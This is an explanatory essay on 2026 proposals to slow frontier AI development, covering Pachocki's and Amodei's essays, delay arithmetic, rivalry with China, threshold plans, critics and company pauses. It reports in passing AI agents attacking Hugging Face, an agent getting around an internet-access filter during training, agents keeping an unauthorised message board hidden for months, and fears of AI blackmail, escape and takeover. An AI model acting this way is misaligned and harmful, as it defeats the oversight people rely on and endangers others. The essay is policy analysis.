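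Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, went further in an essay of 6 September, "An Alien Mind". He wrote that "no one is prepared" for what will happen if machines keep getting more intelligent this quickly, according to The Tribune's *'No one ready for consequences of AI's rapid rise'*. One reason he gave was that AI is "grown more than designed", so nobody can assume that it follows human principles. Another was that no laboratory had solved alignment (making AI try to do the right thing by human standards) well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

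Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate, bargain with or blackmail* reports that Pachocki also feared a few people with powerful computers could do work that once took thousands of experts. Perfect alignment would make that worse, since the machines would do whatever their few owners wanted. Pachocki said OpenAI would, on its own, hold back further scaling when necessary. He expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers shared a safety standard.

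Pachocki's essay also counts against the view that nobody can influence the direction of research. According to the summary by Mowshowitz (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki thought developers could steer progress but had so far mostly steered it towards self-improving AI. If he is right, a developer could slow work on self-improving AI without slowing its other research.

Six days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to improve AI more slowly, for two reasons. First, AI had begun to speed up its own development, so it could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it. Second, the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective", so he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could use hijacked computers to take over the entire internet.

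Both reasons are about loss of control. Unreadiness comes in only when he adds that society must have a say in how people use AI and needs time for public deliberation. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer lets independent evaluators work inside the company with the access of an employee.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
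3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support. Musk wrote that "Dario is right," but according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would not address Amodei's main concern, because a company can use an unreleased system to build the next one.

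### The arithmetic of delay

Amodei wrote that "an extra year or two" before AI becomes critically capable, if developers spent it on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk. One way to judge the size of that delay is to ask how far AI would otherwise advance in the same time. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks, mostly in software, that a system completes half the time. It counts the hours a skilled person would need. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says this length doubles roughly every four months. One year then contains three doublings and two years contain six, so task length grows by a factor of

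2^(12/4) = 8 in one year, and 2^(24/4) = 64 in two.

If a system can handle 16-hour tasks today and that length doubles every four months, its successors could handle 128-hour tasks in a year (about three working weeks) and 1,024-hour tasks in two years (about half a working year). This projection depends heavily on the doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024 and about 196 days for the period since 2019.

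| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 17 times | 295 times |
| Four months | 8 times | 64 times |
| 196 days | 3.6 times | 13 times |

These figures describe a complete halt, whereas Amodei wants a slower pace. The longer developers wait before slowing down, the more sharply they must slow to gain the same amount of time. If the critical level is *k* doublings away, and developers stretch each doubling from 4 months to *T* months, they gain *k*(*T* − 4) months. If the level is two years away at the present pace, or six doublings, they can gain a year by stretching each doubling to 6 months. If it is only six months away, or one and a half doublings, they must stretch each doubling to 12 months, a third of the present speed, to gain a year.

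A 64-fold increase in the length of tasks AI systems can complete does not make them 64 times as dangerous. Some doublings may add almost no danger, and the next may let a system cause serious harm for the first time. Half a year of bookkeeping may threaten nobody, while stealing a password can take minutes. A 50% success rate would be useless to a surgeon but enough for a criminal who can try a thousand times. Danger also depends on what a system attempts, how well its safeguards work, and whether defenders have the same tools.

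The factor is even less informative about readiness, because a one-year delay gives parliaments and courts the same amount of time to act however many doublings it prevents. The EU's 16-month postponement of its rules for high-risk AI is already longer than the shorter of Amodei's two delays.

Whether a year is long enough therefore depends on how people use it. The tasks Amodei lists in Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* are all work for developers. They are to run the laboratories more reliably, improve alignment, learn to see what happens inside AI models (interpretability), and test them better. Even complete success would give developers AI that obeys its owners without changing society's laws.

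A pause would make society readier only if people outside AI research also used the time. Legislators would have to give inspectors the power to stop a dangerous training run, and somebody would have to train the inspectors. Hospitals and power companies would have to fix the weaknesses that AI systems can exploit. Governments would have to settle who may control the most capable systems and how to compensate people who lose their jobs. The 2023 signers had already called for much of this.

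More than three years have passed since then, which provides some evidence of what institutions do with extra time. Britain and the United States set up government institutes to test AI, and the EU opened an office to supervise general-purpose models. But the European Commission withdrew its proposal for AI liability rules in 2025, and the American government's main agreement with the largest developers, signed in September 2026, is voluntary. The passage of time alone did not make society ready. A pause might have forced legislators to act faster, but it might also have let them relax.

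Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have "made little sense" because there was nothing useful to do with it. He wrote that studying the alignment of the models of that time would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. LeCun made a similar objection with his comparison to designing seat belts before there is a car, but Amodei believes that models worth studying now exist. He may be right about alignment research. But governments did not need a deceptive AI model to train inspectors or write liability laws, so a pause in 2023 could have helped society prepare for AI more than it helped researchers learn to control it.

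### Rivalry with China

People who oppose a slowdown often accept that society is unready but argue that a rival would not wait. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected Amodei's proposal in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Amodei shares much of this worry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

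He himself estimates that Chinese models are generally 6 to 12 months behind American ones, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. If a slowdown delayed American companies by a year or two and Chinese laboratories kept their speed, the American companies would lose that lead and might fall as much as 18 months behind. But the Chinese laboratories might slow down somewhat too, because laboratories that follow can copy from the leaders, for instance by training on the leading models' answers, and they would have less to copy.

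Amodei therefore wants to widen the gap with China while pacing AI development. He supports limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and better protection against model theft (The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). But he also wants China to cooperate eventually, and the chip limits make that harder because they give Chinese officials reason to distrust his proposal to slow down together. The Chinese reply, in Alberto's account, was that his plan came from a "Cold War playbook", and the state newspaper *Global Times* called it an attempt to preserve American dominance and shut China out of governing AI.

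The objection is strong against a long slowdown by American companies alone, but weak against a short one, since Anthropic's six-week delay uses up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead. It does not apply to an agreement that both countries join and can verify. Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei has not said whether he would want a pause that included everybody. If he would, his disagreement with supporters of a ban is about diplomacy. Otherwise, his opposition to a pause has to rest on his other reasons, that AI will bring great benefits and that careful people can build it safely.

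The White House and China agreed in September on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The hotline cannot be used to verify a slowdown, but the two governments are unlikely to allow inspections of each other's data centres before they have begun exchanging warnings.

### Thresholds instead of dates

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each proposed tying progress to conditions instead of a fixed delay. Amodei wants a law under which public agencies or licensed testers examine frontier models and can block their training or release. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one.

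How much that wait would slow progress depends on how often a company produces such a model. If it did so every six months and the wait added two or three months to each cycle, progress would fall to between two-thirds and three-quarters of its former speed. If the company used the wait for other work it had to do anyway, progress would hardly slow. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI called the waiting periods "too fast" and said nothing in the plan would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically.

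OpenAI proposed capability thresholds that developers may not cross until they show their safeguards are good enough. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that even a perfectly aligned system might escape human control if it went too far beyond human understanding. The limits could rise as safeguards and people's abilities improve, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). This is close to a readiness test, because the permitted capability depends on what people can cope with.

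To set the thresholds, OpenAI suggests using *perplexity*, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model gave probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, … *p*ₙ to the *n* words that actually came next, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

A model that gave three words the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, which means its average uncertainty was the same as in a choice among four equally likely words. Perplexity is easy to calculate and falls steadily as models improve, but, as with task length, nobody can tell from it what a model would do to a power grid. Pachocki himself admitted that it is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*.

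OpenAI's first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. A company can test that by having a model try to hide something from its monitors. But OpenAI did not say where the threshold should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Amodei's plan relies on law, so it may take effect too late if institutions are as slow as he says. OpenAI's plan relies on agreement among laboratories, so it could start sooner, but it would leave the decision to unelected technology leaders, which the 2023 signers opposed.

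### Who gains from a slowdown

Critics have suspected the motives behind these calls from the beginning. Musk registered his own AI company, xAI, two weeks before the 2023 letter appeared. A pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4 would have given any newcomer six months to catch up with OpenAI. Companies that are already ahead may be tempted to support costly rules instead, because these can keep newcomers out.

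In 2026 the warnings came from companies that were raising large sums. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Anthropic had filed draft documents to sell shares to the public and that xAI had raised $20 billion in a single round. Some readers took Amodei's September essay for marketing, because warning that a product might take over the internet implies that it is very powerful.

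A selfish motive does not make an argument false. The break-in at Hugging Face happened whether or not Anthropic profits from talking about it. But motive matters when the public has to take a company's word, for instance that its safeguards work or that it stopped a training run. What companies support in private is better evidence of their motives than their essays. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI agreed with much of Amodei's November proposal but said Anthropic "has to be judged on the basis of its actions". By his account, the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted was an industry draft from October. The draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if catastrophe was imminent.

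Amodei now says that states should remain free to pass stronger laws and that he will make federal legislation one of his priorities. He has also promised to let in evaluators, and that promise is a fair test of how far such commitments go. Mowshowitz reports that the laboratories have let evaluators in but, to protect trade secrets, have not given them the full access that employees have.

### The view that slowing is too little

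The AI researcher David Krueger thinks slowing down is not enough. In 2023 he suggested the idea of a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI, which Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed. He disagrees with them about slowing down. He reasons that if nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, building one two years later only delays the loss of control by two years. Slowing down would help only if researchers solved the problem in the time gained, and nobody can promise that.

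Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that it would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in place. Anyone can check whether this readiness condition has been met, but a legislature could satisfy it by passing bad rules.

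Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object to judging models one at a time because scientists cannot reliably tell what harm a model could do. A regulator might therefore approve a dangerous model and give the company official permission to continue. This is a good argument against treating approval as proof of safety, but a test that catches half the dangerous models is still better than none, as long as nobody becomes less careful because of it.

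Narayanan and Kapoor take the opposite view, that drastic measures meant for superintelligence would do great harm if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. They fear that a few licensed companies would end up with most of the power. Both sides think the other's mistake could be very harmful. A slowdown with a fixed end would do less harm than a permanent ban if it proved to be a mistake, but if Krueger is right, it would also be much less useful.

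### What the companies paused

The first pauses by major developers came more than three years after the 2023 letter. In August 2026 Axios reported that, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had imposed a two-week pause on part of the training that prepares its latest models for release. The company delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Less than a week later, it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model.

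OpenAI paused again in September, this time halting training and evaluation of its most capable models, after one of its agents got around a filter on internet access during training. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026) that the company would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met that condition. The company later wrote that the pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage and that it did not know whether its rivals followed comparable standards. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company gave this disadvantage as a reason for common rules.

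Anthropic delayed the first long stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work and said it had found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. At a doubling time of four months, task length grows about 27% in six weeks, so the delay was small by that measure. However, Anthropic was about to sell its shares, which gave it some reason to avoid even a short delay.

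Meta also held back a model over safety and security concerns. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, cited this delay in September while implying that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). If each company delays its own models when it finds a problem, they may not all need to slow down together. But a company can act only on problems it notices, and Mowshowitz recounts in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI's agents had shared an unauthorised message board for months before the company discovered it, which happened only because the agents had attacked someone else.

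All of these delays were voluntary, and the companies used them to improve their own security and alignment. No company made resuming work depend on a new law, a working regulator or a public decision.
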